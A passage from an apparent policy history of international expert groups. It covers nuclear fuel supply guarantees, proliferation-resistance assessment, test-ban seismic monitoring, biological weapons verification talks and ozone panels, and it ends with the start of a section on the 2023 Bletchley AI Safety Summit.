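The group's 1982 report set out three options. Under the strictest, the IAEA would control all plutonium stocks continuously, and owners who wanted plutonium back would have to file a statement of use, which the agency could assess before releasing any. Under the loosest, states would register excess stocks voluntarily and get them back on request. Delegates argued most about whether the IAEA could refuse to return plutonium if it doubted that the owner's purpose was peaceful. Without that power, the agency could have done little more than store and inspect the plutonium,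 but the same power could have let it stop Japan from fuelling its own reactors. The European Commission had already said it could accept a scheme only if the scheme did not discriminate or hinder the Community's nuclear industry. The group finished without a consensus.

A parallel group studied shared storage of spent fuel. It found that costs per tonne stopped falling once a store held about 5,000 tonnes, so countries with smaller programmes would save money by sharing one. But those countries mostly wanted someone else to take their waste permanently, and in the group's main scenarios the host returned the fuel after some years.

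Berkhout attributes these failures to a problem that dates back to the Baruch Plan, which is that other states thought they would lose control of their own fuel policy without gaining enough security in return. Between 1975 and 1977 the IAEA studied regional fuel cycle centres and estimated that they could cut the cost of reprocessing, plutonium fuel and waste management by a factor of two or three for small programmes, but nobody built one. Berkhout's evidence also suggests that industry met the demand first, because the French and British reprocessing companies signed large foreign contracts in 1978 and 1979 that gave utilities the service without a new institution. By 1997 the world had a surplus of about 150 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, and one projection had it reaching 250 tonnes by 2010.

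### The 2005 expert group and the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

Interest in supply guarantees revived after 2003, when investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2004 the IAEA's Director General appointed an expert group on multilateral approaches to the fuel cycle, which reported in early 2005. A key part of its proposed strategy, according to the industry's World Nuclear Association, was to offer extra assurances of supply to countries that volunteered not to develop enrichment or reprocessing. This commitment had to be voluntary because the NPT does not forbid either activity.

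The approaches it suggested, which Nuclear Engineering International listed, offer buyers different things. Under one, the IAEA would guarantee supply, perhaps by running a fuel bank. Under another, the owners of existing plants would voluntarily convert them to multinational control, with partners from inside and outside the NPT. Countries could also build new plants together and share the ownership or the output.

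Part-ownership comes closest to solving the long-term problem that Neff and Jacoby described, since a shareholder does not have to look for a new contract every ten years. It also brings more people close to sensitive equipment, as INFCE's experts had warned. Khan obtained centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, an enrichment company that three European countries had set up.

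Governments and companies soon produced so many plans that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published a survey of them, *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The plans included an American fuel reserve, a Russian enrichment centre open to foreign shareholders, and British "enrichment bonds", under which a supplier's government would promise in advance not to block deliveries for political reasons. In terms of the invented example, a reserve reduces the loss from a cut-off, while a bond makes a cut-off less likely. The bond arguably addressed the problem more directly, but a buyer would have had to trust the government to keep its promise during a crisis.

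The United States announced the most ambitious plan, the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, in February 2006. A few supplier nations would provide fuel and take it back after use, while user nations would run reactors and commit to forgoing enrichment and reprocessing. The plan kept Carter's aim of limiting reprocessing abroad but reversed his domestic policy, since the United States would resume reprocessing with new techniques that kept plutonium mixed with other materials.

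Sixteen countries signed the partnership's principles in September 2007, and nine more signed later. Seventeen others attended only as observers. South Africa's minerals minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, said that exporting uranium only to buy it back refined would conflict with national policy. Critics argued more generally that even discussing a supply guarantee could encourage the enrichment plants it was meant to prevent. If the world was about to divide permanently into suppliers and users, a country with any interest in enrichment had a reason to start before the list of suppliers closed.

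The partnership failed mainly in the United States. American arms control groups told Congress that it would cost over $100 billion and undermine non-proliferation policy, and the Congressional Budget Office found reprocessing considerably more expensive than direct disposal. Congress gave the programme less than half the money requested for 2008. The next administration cancelled the domestic part in April 2009. In 2010 the members renamed the remaining partnership the International Framework for Nuclear Energy Cooperation, which was a discussion forum and offered no fuel.

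### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's own fuel bank began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million if governments contributed twice as much. The United States gave about $49 million and the European Union up to €25 million, and the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan made up the rest. The total of about $150 million was meant to pay for the uranium and at least 20 years of operation.

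The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Six members abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which all had current or past enrichment programmes. Kazakhstan agreed to host the bank at a metal plant in Oskemen, and French and Kazakh companies delivered the uranium in late 2019.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for the first core of one large reactor or about three reloads. That is roughly three years of fuel for a country with a single reactor, but it would make little difference to Japan or South Korea. The uranium is stored as a chemical compound, uranium hexafluoride, so a buyer would still need a company willing to make it into fuel assemblies. The guarantee therefore does not cover fabrication, the stage at which an interruption does most harm.

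A state can buy from the bank only if its normal supply has failed and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must have comprehensive IAEA safeguards in force, the agency must have found no diversion of the state's declared material, and the state's safeguards record must not be in dispute before the board. The state pays the market price in advance. It does not have to give up enrichment, which was the condition of the American partnership that many buyers disliked most.

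These rules are sensible for distributing uranium, but they limit what the bank can do for non-proliferation. Suppliers are most likely to cut off a state whose safeguards record is in dispute, such as Iran, and the bank turns away the same state. India, Pakistan and Israel cannot use the bank either, because they have not accepted comprehensive safeguards. Commercial suppliers are willing to supply most of the states that do qualify.

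No state is known to have bought fuel from the bank, but this alone is weak evidence of failure, because the bank is a form of insurance and may never be needed. A better test is whether the bank has led any country to drop plans for enrichment, and there is no clear case of this. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a binding agreement with the United States in 2009, but it did so before the board had approved the bank, and it received access to American nuclear trade in return.

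World Nuclear News' *Calm approach the right strategy for energy security, says panel* reports a preliminary finding from a speaker named Hanly that American utilities might have limited ability to manage a long supply disruption by themselves. She described the American Assured Fuel Reserve, a separate national stock, as a potential short-term backstop, and said that fuel banks were for emergencies. For ordinary security, she wanted more open reporting of inventories and more diverse suppliers. The World Nuclear Association has looked further ahead, to regional fuel cycle centres once regional demand is large enough to justify them.

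### Intrinsic and extrinsic barriers

If a country is going to have nuclear plants anyway, their design may affect the risk of proliferation. The IAEA distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic barriers to proliferation. Intrinsic barriers come from the technical design, such as a process that never separates pure plutonium. Extrinsic barriers come from decisions by states, and include safeguards agreements, export controls and contracts to return spent fuel.

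The two can work against each other. Pilat points out that radiation makes material harder to steal but also interferes with inspectors' measuring instruments and raises the plant's operating costs. A designer can also make them work together, for example by removing routes an operator could use to divert material or by giving inspectors better access. Pilat considers this the most promising direction, though he notes that nobody had yet shown that it was affordable.

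By about 2000, analysts were trying to measure proliferation resistance instead of just describing it. An American task force listed attributes of a fuel cycle that act as barriers to proliferation. In later frameworks, experts typically scored each processing step against a similar list and combined the scores into a rating such as high, medium or low.

### The Generation IV method

The Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments working on six advanced reactor designs, formed a working group in December 2002 to develop a method that could also help designers. Nishimura, Bari and colleagues (2004) set out their method in *Development of a Methodology to Assess Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*. The approach starts from what an opponent might do instead of from a list of attributes.

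The analysts begin by defining a threat. For proliferation, the actor is the state that hosts the plant. The analysts specify how many weapons it wants and of what kind, what skills and resources it has, and which strategy it follows. The state might secretly divert declared material, misuse a declared plant to make undeclared material, openly break its commitments and use what it has, or build separate hidden facilities.

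Next the analysts divide the nuclear system into parts, such as the reactor, the fuel store and the reprocessing plant, and look in each part for material or equipment the state could use. They then link actions into pathways. In one pathway, the state might remove spent fuel from a store, leave a dummy assembly to hide the gap from inspectors, and reprocess the fuel in a secret plant. The analysts estimate six measures for each step, combine them for the whole pathway, and compare pathways. Early in a design they rely on expert judgement, and they add calculations as details become available.

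Bari, Peterson and colleagues (2009), in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Evaluation Methodology Development and Applications*, used slightly different names for the measures.

| Name in 2009 | Name in 2004 | What the analysts estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Proliferation technical difficulty | The skill and handling ability the state needs |
| Proliferation cost | Proliferation resources | The money and staff it needs |
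| Proliferation time | Proliferation time | The least time the project would take |
| Material type | Fissile material quality | How useful the material is for a bomb |
| Detection probability | Detection time | How likely inspectors are to notice (in 2004, how soon they could notice and confirm it) |
| Detection resource efficiency | Detection resources | The inspection effort that safeguards require |

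The first four describe the state's task, and the last two describe the inspectors'. Nishimura and colleagues allowed analysts to combine results from different pathways but thought it more useful to compare the pathways and find the ones that matter most. A state needs only one workable pathway. If a plant has nine difficult pathways to bomb material and one easy one, an average would make it look well protected.

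### The sodium fast reactor study

The working group tested the method on a hypothetical plant, which Bari and colleagues describe. It had four medium-sized sodium-cooled fast reactors, with a dry fuel store and a reprocessing facility on the same site. The analysts considered diversion, misuse, open breakout, theft and sabotage, and compared design options.

For diversion, the analysts could systematically identify targets and plausible routes, and could distinguish between designs. For misuse, they had to consider complicated combinations of equipment, because a state cannot make weapon material by misusing a single machine. Along a given route, some measures and steps usually dominated the result. Breakout was more a variation on diversion and misuse than a separate threat, since a state that no longer cares about detection will make different choices. The time it had to finish depended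 partly on how other governments would react, which the method leaves out.

The most concrete finding about theft was that the material most attractive to thieves was concentrated in four places: the parking area for casks of spent fuel arriving from ordinary reactors, the area where staff stored and washed that fuel, and two shielded cells in the fuel cycle facility, one filled with air and the other with inert gas. Designers could use this result directly to decide where to put guards, walls and cameras.

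The study was less successful at measurement. Experts could judge technical difficulty, cost, time and material type from a preliminary design, but the two detection measures, especially detection probability, were harder to estimate. These two measures depend most on safeguards, which Pilat considers essential to any useful barrier. Bari and colleagues also concluded that the group needed to test the measures on more targets and reconsider the exact form of the metrics. Most of the lessons they report concern the method rather than whether anyone should build such a plant.

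The US government's draft assessment of the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, released in January 2009, drew on the method for its technical analysis. The assessment concluded that recycling spent fuel might help the United States offer fuel services that discouraged other countries from enriching and reprocessing. It also noted that recycling separates material that is relatively attractive for weapons use, a risk that the once-through cycle avoids. The technical analysis could describe both effects, but deciding which mattered more required a further judgement. The domestic part of the programme ended three months after the draft's release, for other reasons.

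### The National Academies' criticism

The Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency asked the National Academy of Sciences whether such assessments were useful to decision-makers. The Academy's committee reported in 2013 that officials knew about the scoring frameworks but rarely used them. It identified only a few assessments meant to guide research on future reactors, and could not tell whether any had influenced a decision. Policy-makers told the committee that the frameworks had revealed no proliferation problems they did not already know about.

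The committee's main technical objection was that the scores look more objective than they are. No framework simulates a real plant. Experts assign the scores, often through poor or undocumented procedures, and few analysts had checked how much the result would change if the experts' scores or the weights changed.

An invented example shows why that check matters. Suppose experts rate two fuel cycles out of five, with higher scores meaning more resistance. Cycle A gets 5 for its material and 2 for ease of detection. Cycle B gets 3 and 4. With equal weights, both average 3.5. If material counts for 60 per cent, A scores higher, by 3.8 to 3.4. If detection counts for 60 per cent, B scores higher, by 3.6 to 3.2. A minister who saw only the totals would not know that the ranking depended on the weights.

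The committee also doubted that analysts could assess plants that might open 20 or 30 years later. Analysts can predict how fast a material will decay, but not how a plant's pipes will be laid out, how it will be inspected or which country it will be in. INFCE's experts had given similar reasons in 1980 for refusing to rank fuel cycles.

Some analysts wanted to go further and calculate proliferation risk, which also takes account of the country. For each pathway, they multiply the likelihood that a state will choose it by its chance of success and by the consequences, and then add up the results. Engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents in a comparable way, but unlike reactor equipment, a state can change its behaviour to avoid inspection, or abandon a blocked pathway and invent another. The probabilities are also hard to estimate because there have been few cases of proliferation,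 most of them secret. The committee found no model of an adaptive opponent with a record of real-world success, and it advised against adding one to the frameworks for the time being.

The committee did see some use for the frameworks in comparing the physical properties of fuel cycles and showing where safeguards would add most. Officials elsewhere in the US government used similar tools to choose which countries to help with nuclear, chemical and biological security, and found the tools useful when they took part in the analysis themselves. For most nuclear decisions, though, officials preferred a team of specialists working on one country and one technology, often with intelligence agencies. The committee thought a short list of well-chosen questions would often be enough for research decisions. It recommended borrowing from accident analysis better ways of questioning experts and reporting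 uncertainty, and opposed a new or larger research programme on the frameworks.

The developers of these methods have a partial answer. Nishimura and colleagues had preferred nearly a decade earlier to compare pathways rather than calculate a single total, and Bari and colleagues had stressed that even qualitative work helps designers. The IAEA's own method goes further in that direction. It is part of INPRO, a project that helps countries judge whether a nuclear programme is sustainable. Scherer, Bojja and colleagues write in *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles* that the method is about finding weaknesses in a design, "not about assigning scores or rankings". An assessor checks five requirements: the state's commitments, the attractiveness of its material and technology, ease of safeguarding, several independent barriers, and a workable combination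 of them all. A failed criterion shows where the designer or the state has more to do.

This mostly addresses the complaint about false precision, although assessors still rate attractiveness on a five-step scale from very low to very high. It does less to address concerns about the country. Each state carries out its own INPRO assessment, which covers only declared facilities and leaves out secret plants, illicit purchases and intent. The assessment can help an honest government choose a better design, but a supplier deciding whether to trust a buyer would need other evidence.

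Any such measure could also become a new condition of supply. Pilat worries about advanced states that consider design barriers irrelevant to themselves and want them only for others. Buyers would see another rule that applied only to them, like those of the 1970s. He thinks governments are more likely to accept inexpensive measures that hardly affect a plant's operation, and measures they can defend as protection against terrorists, who threaten both suppliers and buyers.

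## Technical groups and binding treaties, 1976 to 2001

INFCE and the supply committee that followed it were not working under or toward a treaty, so governments could quote or ignore what they produced. In the same period, other expert groups worked on nuclear tests, biological weapons and the ozone layer for governments that already had a treaty or were considering one. The work on nuclear tests and ozone led to rules that most states now follow, while the work on biological weapons led to a negotiation that collapsed in 2001.

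### The Group of Scientific Experts

For 15 years after the 1958 conference of experts, seismologists met diplomats in Geneva only occasionally. After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. Console, an Italian seismologist who was at the meeting, writes in *The GSE Story* (2025) that they wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. Sweden took up the idea, and on 22 July 1976 the negotiating body in Geneva, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE).

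The group had a narrow mandate to specify a worldwide monitoring system, including its stations, communication links, data centres and costs. It did not have to say whether a test ban was a good idea. It also left aside the question of how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which had caused the most trouble after 1958. In 1991 the group acknowledged that it had not yet addressed this question, although it was of "crucial importance" to states. The group aimed to give every government the same measurements and let each judge for itself what they meant.

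Experts from 21 members of the negotiating body, including India and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT, attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union and Britain missed the first session but came to later ones. The group also invited six countries that had no seat in the negotiations: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and Norway. This made scientific sense because a global network needs stations in places that may not be represented in negotiations. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, became the group's scientific secretary. Later, any non-member could take part on request. According to a 1984 report to the Conference on Disarmament, experts from 30 states had taken part under the mandate in force since 1979.

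The group divided its work among five study groups, each with two leaders. The pairs included a Canadian and an East German, a West German and a Czechoslovak, and a Norwegian and a Bulgarian. Political disagreements still arose. According to the group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), some delegations considered the work "organically linked" to progress on a test-ban treaty and wanted future plans to reflect that. Others replied that this was outside the group's technical responsibilities. The experts scheduled their next session.

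The drawback of the narrow mandate was that the group spent most of its existence developing a system for a treaty that nobody was negotiating. American, British and Soviet talks on a test ban had stopped in 1980. But the mandate also allowed the experts to continue through the worst years of the Cold War, because their governments had to agree only on the next test of the system.

### Three global tests

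The experts distinguished two kinds of data. Level I data are a few numbers that describe a tremor, such as when it reached the station and how strong it was. Level II data are the full recording, which takes up far more space. In the 1970s, analysts read the numbers off a paper trace and sent them by telex over the network that weather services used, at about 80 bits per second. Sending full recordings was practical only on request.

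The first global test ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984 and used only Level I data. The weather network carried the messages reliably in many parts of the world, and most of the group's procedures worked. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings as well, and the following year the group agreed to try it.

The second test took place between 22 April and 9 June 1991. The group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days. Four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, received about 65,000 signal detections and more than 80,000 recording segments. Each centre analysed the data, and the four then compared results.

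The experts openly reported the test's problems. About a fifth of the detections arrived late, and more than half of all detections could not be matched to any event. Around half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many European quarry blasts but had thin coverage of Africa and South America. The four centres also disagreed. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four, and 60 per cent by at least three. These disagreements were probably one reason the group used a single centre in the next test.

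The third test ran from January 1995 to February 2000, with a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. The plan called for 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre eventually drew on over 200 facilities, including some that monitored sound waves in the air and the sea or sampled the air for radioactive material. Its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events.

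Formal talks on a test ban treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994, after the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had stopped testing and the United States had done the same in 1992. The negotiators needed a monitoring system, and the GSE had one running. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty, largely because of the group. He was describing his own work, but the timetable supports his claim. The prototype centre's software and many of its trained staff moved to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna.

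### The test-ban treaty's present status

India blocked consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva in 1996, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, and the treaty opened for signature that September. India objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm and that it could not enter into force without India's ratification. Neither objection concerned seismology. Indian experts had attended the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) from its first session, but 20 years of shared technical work did not change their government's position.

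More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force because all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors must ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. At least seven of the nine had sent experts to the GSE.

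The monitoring system is largely in place and working, although the treaty has been waiting three decades to enter into force. The states that signed it pay for a preparatory commission in Vienna, which runs the stations and sends the data to governments. The stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. However, the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

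### VEREX and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, did not provide for inspections, so its members set up a voluntary exchange of information to make up for this. SIPRI found that by 1993 only 58 of the more than 130 members had ever taken part, and only 12 had done so in all seven rounds.

In September 1991 the members of the convention set up an expert group, known as VEREX, to "identify and examine potential verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint". The Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth chaired the group, which was open to every member. It met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

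Unlike INFCE's organisers, the governments that wrote this mandate included a next step. The report needed consensus, but a majority of members could call a conference to examine it, and that conference could decide on further action.

The experts listed 21 measures and judged each against six criteria, including how much information it provided, whether it could tell permitted work from prohibited work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets. VEREX's *Report* (1993) includes these assessments:

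| Measure | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring publications | Help choose sites to inspect, at low cost | Gives a partial picture, since not all relevant work is published |
| Mandatory declarations | Provide baseline information on development, production and stockpiling | No state is likely to declare a prohibited activity |
| Satellites | Cover large areas | Work with microbes has few distinctive outward signs |
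| Aircraft | Perhaps help at an open-air test site | Low chance of detecting a violation elsewhere |
| Samples taken outside the fence | Add evidence at open-air sites | High risk of both false alarms and missed agents |

Watching from outside was evidently of little use, since a vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use the same steel tanks to grow microbes and look much the same from the air. The remaining measures required people to go inside, where they could interview staff, look at equipment, check records and take samples. An inspector would still need to know what quantity of each microbe was too much, but the convention allows any agent in quantities that have a peaceful justification and gives no figures. The experts noted that many measures would need agreed lists of agents, which were difficult to draw up.

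The experts concluded that no single measure could reliably separate permitted from prohibited activity. They also examined five combinations of measures, though only as illustrations, and found that some measures were more useful together. A declaration, for example, gives an inspector something to check, and an inspection gives a state a reason to declare honestly. But combining measures could also add to their drawbacks.

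Two trial inspections provided some practical evidence. The Netherlands and Canada held one at a large vaccine facility, and Britain held the other at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This was useful for addressing companies' concerns, but the trials did not show how likely inspectors would be to catch a government that was hiding something, which was the generals' concern.

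VEREX concluded that some of the measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the convention. Every government could accept this conclusion, partly because it was so vague. Unlike the Geneva experts of 1958, who gave figures that later data could prove wrong, VEREX gave no figures for any measure or combination of measures. Both supporters and opponents of inspections could therefore cite its report.

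### The protocol talks, 1995 to 2001

Enough members asked for a conference, the next step in VEREX's mandate, and it met from 19 to 30 September 1994 with the report on its agenda (BWC Special Conference, *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole*, 1994). The conference created a new Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals that could go into "a legally binding instrument".

The Ad Hoc Group's mandate, reproduced in Dando and Whitby (2025), required measures that covered all relevant facilities and were reliable, cost-effective and non-discriminatory, while intruding as little as possible. These requirements were very hard to combine, because VEREX had found that less intrusive measures were generally less informative. Like VEREX, the group was open to every member of the convention. Egypt and Morocco, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, also took part (BWC Ad Hoc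 Group, 1997).

Tóth chaired this group as well, and by spring 2001 he had put together a complete draft protocol. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, an international organisation would visit some of them, and members could ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation. Developing countries had also pressed for a promise, already raised in VEREX, that the convention would not be used to restrict peaceful trade in biotechnology. Western suppliers did not want to give up their export controls, so the draft contained a compromise that neither side liked much.

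On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes to the text would not help. It argued that the protocol would not improve its ability to detect violations and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. Wasil and colleagues emphasise the commercial objection. The group worked by consensus, so the rejection ended the negotiation. At the end of that year the United States also tried to end the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

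The American argument about detection was serious, because the draft relied heavily on states declaring their own facilities, and a government with a secret weapons laboratory would not declare it. Defenders of the protocol answered that visits would force such a government to keep its secret work apart from its ordinary industry, making that work more expensive and easier for intelligence agencies to notice. VEREX had found some support for both positions but had no evidence on how large either effect would be. Judging by the trial inspections, the argument about commercial secrets was weaker, but three governments' own reports on two sites were limited evidence against the worries of a whole industry.

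The members have never formally closed the old group. When they later set up another working group to strengthen the convention, they noted that the new group was "without prejudice" to the earlier mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). One of the new group's seven subjects was again compliance and verification.

### The ozone panels

In 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, but they set no limits on the chemicals suspected of destroying it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits. By the end of the 1990s, industrial countries had to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans.

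The negotiators knew that the science was unsettled and expected the numbers to change, so they required expert assessments in the treaty. The members must review their controls at least every four years and must convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. There are now three panels. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, one the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and one the technology and cost of doing without the chemicals. Many members of the technology panel's committees come from the industries concerned, so they know whether a substitute works in practice.

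The next step depends on whether the treaty already covers the chemical. If it does, the members can change the limits by an "adjustment". They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries present and voting. The adjustment binds every member about six months after official notification, without ratification. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

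The first panel reports came out in 1989. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Controlling hydrofluorocarbons, a family of replacement chemicals that warm the climate, was much slower because it required an amendment. The members agreed to the amendment in 2016, and the United States took six years to ratify it.

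The states have adopted their adjustments by consensus, not by vote, so in a sense they gave up less than it seems. But the possibility of a vote presumably makes it harder for one country to hold out. A government that strongly objects can leave the treaty, though it would then face the restrictions on non-members' trade in controlled chemicals.

Member countries report their own production and trade, and the panels do not carry out inspections. Evidence also comes from outside these reports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

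### Soft and hard law

In 2000, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered an influential explanation of why states choose binding rules in some cases and looser ones in others. They judge an agreement by how legally binding it is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives an outside body to interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one.

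On this view, the Biological Weapons Convention is softer than it looks because, although fully binding, it does not define a permitted quantity and gives no inspectorate the authority to check compliance. The test-ban treaty is precise and would give its organisation considerable authority, but it is not yet binding. The Montreal Protocol is strong in every respect except inspection.

Hard law makes promises more credible, because breaking them has heavier consequences and states have less room to interpret their obligations to suit themselves. But it takes longer to negotiate and leaves states with less control over future policy. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect states to prefer soft law when they are unsure how a problem will develop, or when their interests differ too much for a detailed bargain. Soft law can also let states learn before they make a firmer commitment. This fits the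 ozone case, where states first promised to cooperate and added limits two years later. It fits biological weapons less well. States had two decades to learn, but the uncertainty remained because it concerned other governments' intentions more than the science.

In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states' compliance with most of their treaties may not be the good news other scholars had taken it to be, because many treaties ask for little that states would not have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. The deeper a treaty is, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

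Their argument is a reason for caution about the test ban's numbers. Most of the states that have ratified the treaty never had a bomb to test, so their perfect compliance is little evidence that it works. The treaty requires a substantial change in behavior from only a handful of countries, most of which have not ratified it.

### Depth against participation

If deeper treaties are harder to comply with, they should attract fewer members. In a hypothetical example, ten states each emit 100 tonnes of a harmful gas a year. Without a treaty, each would cut 5 tonnes because newer equipment is cleaner. Two would accept cuts of up to 40 tonnes, four up to 20, and four up to 5.

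| Treaty | Members | Cuts promised (tonnes) | Cuts beyond what would have happened anyway (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cuts 5 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone cuts 20 | 6 | 120 | 90 |
| Everyone cuts 40 | 2 | 80 | 70 |
| Each cuts as much as it will accept | 10 | 180 | 130 |
| Everyone cuts 20, with aid for the four reluctant states | 10 | 200 | 150 |

The shallowest treaty has full membership and full compliance but achieves nothing, the outcome that worried Downs and his co-authors. The deepest treaty achieves less than the middle one because so few countries join. The last two rows show ways around this trade-off between depth and membership. Gilligan (2004) argued that it appears only when all members must adopt the same policy, and disappears if they can accept different levels. He also pointed out that the United States wanted as many members as possible when it proposed some of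 the main trade and financial agreements after 1945.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues published the fullest statistical test, *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, in 2013. They collected 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country and counted how many states had ratified each by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. They also recorded whether each text contained certain features, such as numerical targets or a monitoring system. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the number of ratifications, controlling for the other features and for how long the treaty had been open.

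| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Aid available to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Targets deterred some states from joining, as the theory predicts, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Treaties that offered aid had much higher membership. The Montreal Protocol, for example, has targets, monitoring, enforcement and a fund to help developing countries replace the banned chemicals. The model predicted 145 ratifications for it, and Bernauer and colleagues counted 164. They conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

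The estimated effect of aid to developing countries is too large to take literally. It implies that adding such aid to a treaty that would otherwise get 40 ratifications would bring the total to about 300, more than there are countries. Treaties with this kind of aid tend to be big UN agreements that governments meant to be universal from the start, so the estimate may include the effect of that ambition.

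The finding on monitoring is also limited because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had a monitoring clause. A duty to submit an annual report counts the same as a right to search a factory, and they accept that many such clauses may exist mainly on paper. Their data also cover only the ratification of treaties that governments finished negotiating, which leaves out cases where strong inspections caused talks to collapse, as arguably happened with biological weapons.

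*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later paper on the world trade system, also reports that the few studies comparing many agreements find little support for a trade-off between deep commitments and wide membership. It notes that the usual version of the theory compares agreements at the moment they are founded. The Montreal Protocol suggests that such a comparison can miss important later changes. Two dozen countries signed it on the first day, and it required only a partial cut in ozone-depleting chemicals. Over the next two decades, its limits became stricter and nearly every other country joined.

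### Why the biological talks failed

The quality of the expert work does not explain the different outcomes. VEREX was careful and finished on time, and its report led to a negotiation within about a year. The GSE needed 20 years, and its treaty is still not in force.

The most important difference is probably what outsiders can detect. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and a banned CFC spreads through the whole atmosphere, so governments can check on each other from their own territory, with instruments they trust and without entering the suspected state. VEREX found almost nothing comparable for microbes. Any useful system had to start inside laboratories and factories, where governments and companies had the most to protect.

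States had, however, already agreed to let inspectors into private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Wasil and colleagues count 193 members and describe both routine inspections and "challenge" inspections, which follow an accusation. Chemical companies had helped to design the system and wanted to restore their reputation. Chemical inspectors also had an easier job than biological inspectors would have, because an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, while a state can destroy its stock of a microbe and regrow it from a small sample within weeks. A biological inspector could therefore find a factory clean and learn little about what it had made the month before.

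The groups also had different opportunities to test their ideas. The GSE tested its system globally three times and corrected it after each test. The ozone panels report every few years, so they can soon correct a mistaken forecast. VEREX had only 18 months, two trial inspections and no later mandate, so negotiators had to rely on argument to judge how well the draft protocol would work.

No amount of testing would have produced a treaty if the leading powers had not wanted one. The United States supported test ban negotiations in 1994 partly because the Cold War had ended and it was confident in its existing weapons, but the Senate still voted against ratification in 1999. In the ozone case, the largest American producer of CFCs announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. American drug and biotechnology companies had no similar product to sell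 in 2001. They would have borne much of the cost of visits, while any benefit would have gone to everyone.

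## The first international AI reports and joint tests, 2023 to 2026

### The invitation to China

In November 2023 the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. British politicians argued until the last week over whether China should attend.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that any serious strategy for AI safety had to include all the leading AI powers. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing treated AI as a tool of state control and that nobody could expect it to keep the summit's agreements. A declaration and a scientific report contain few commitments that a government could break, though her argument would be a good reason for caution about a treaty.

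A more relevant worry was that China might learn something useful, so the organisers divided the summit. A Chinese vice-minister took part on the first day, and his government signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met AI companies to discuss testing their new models.

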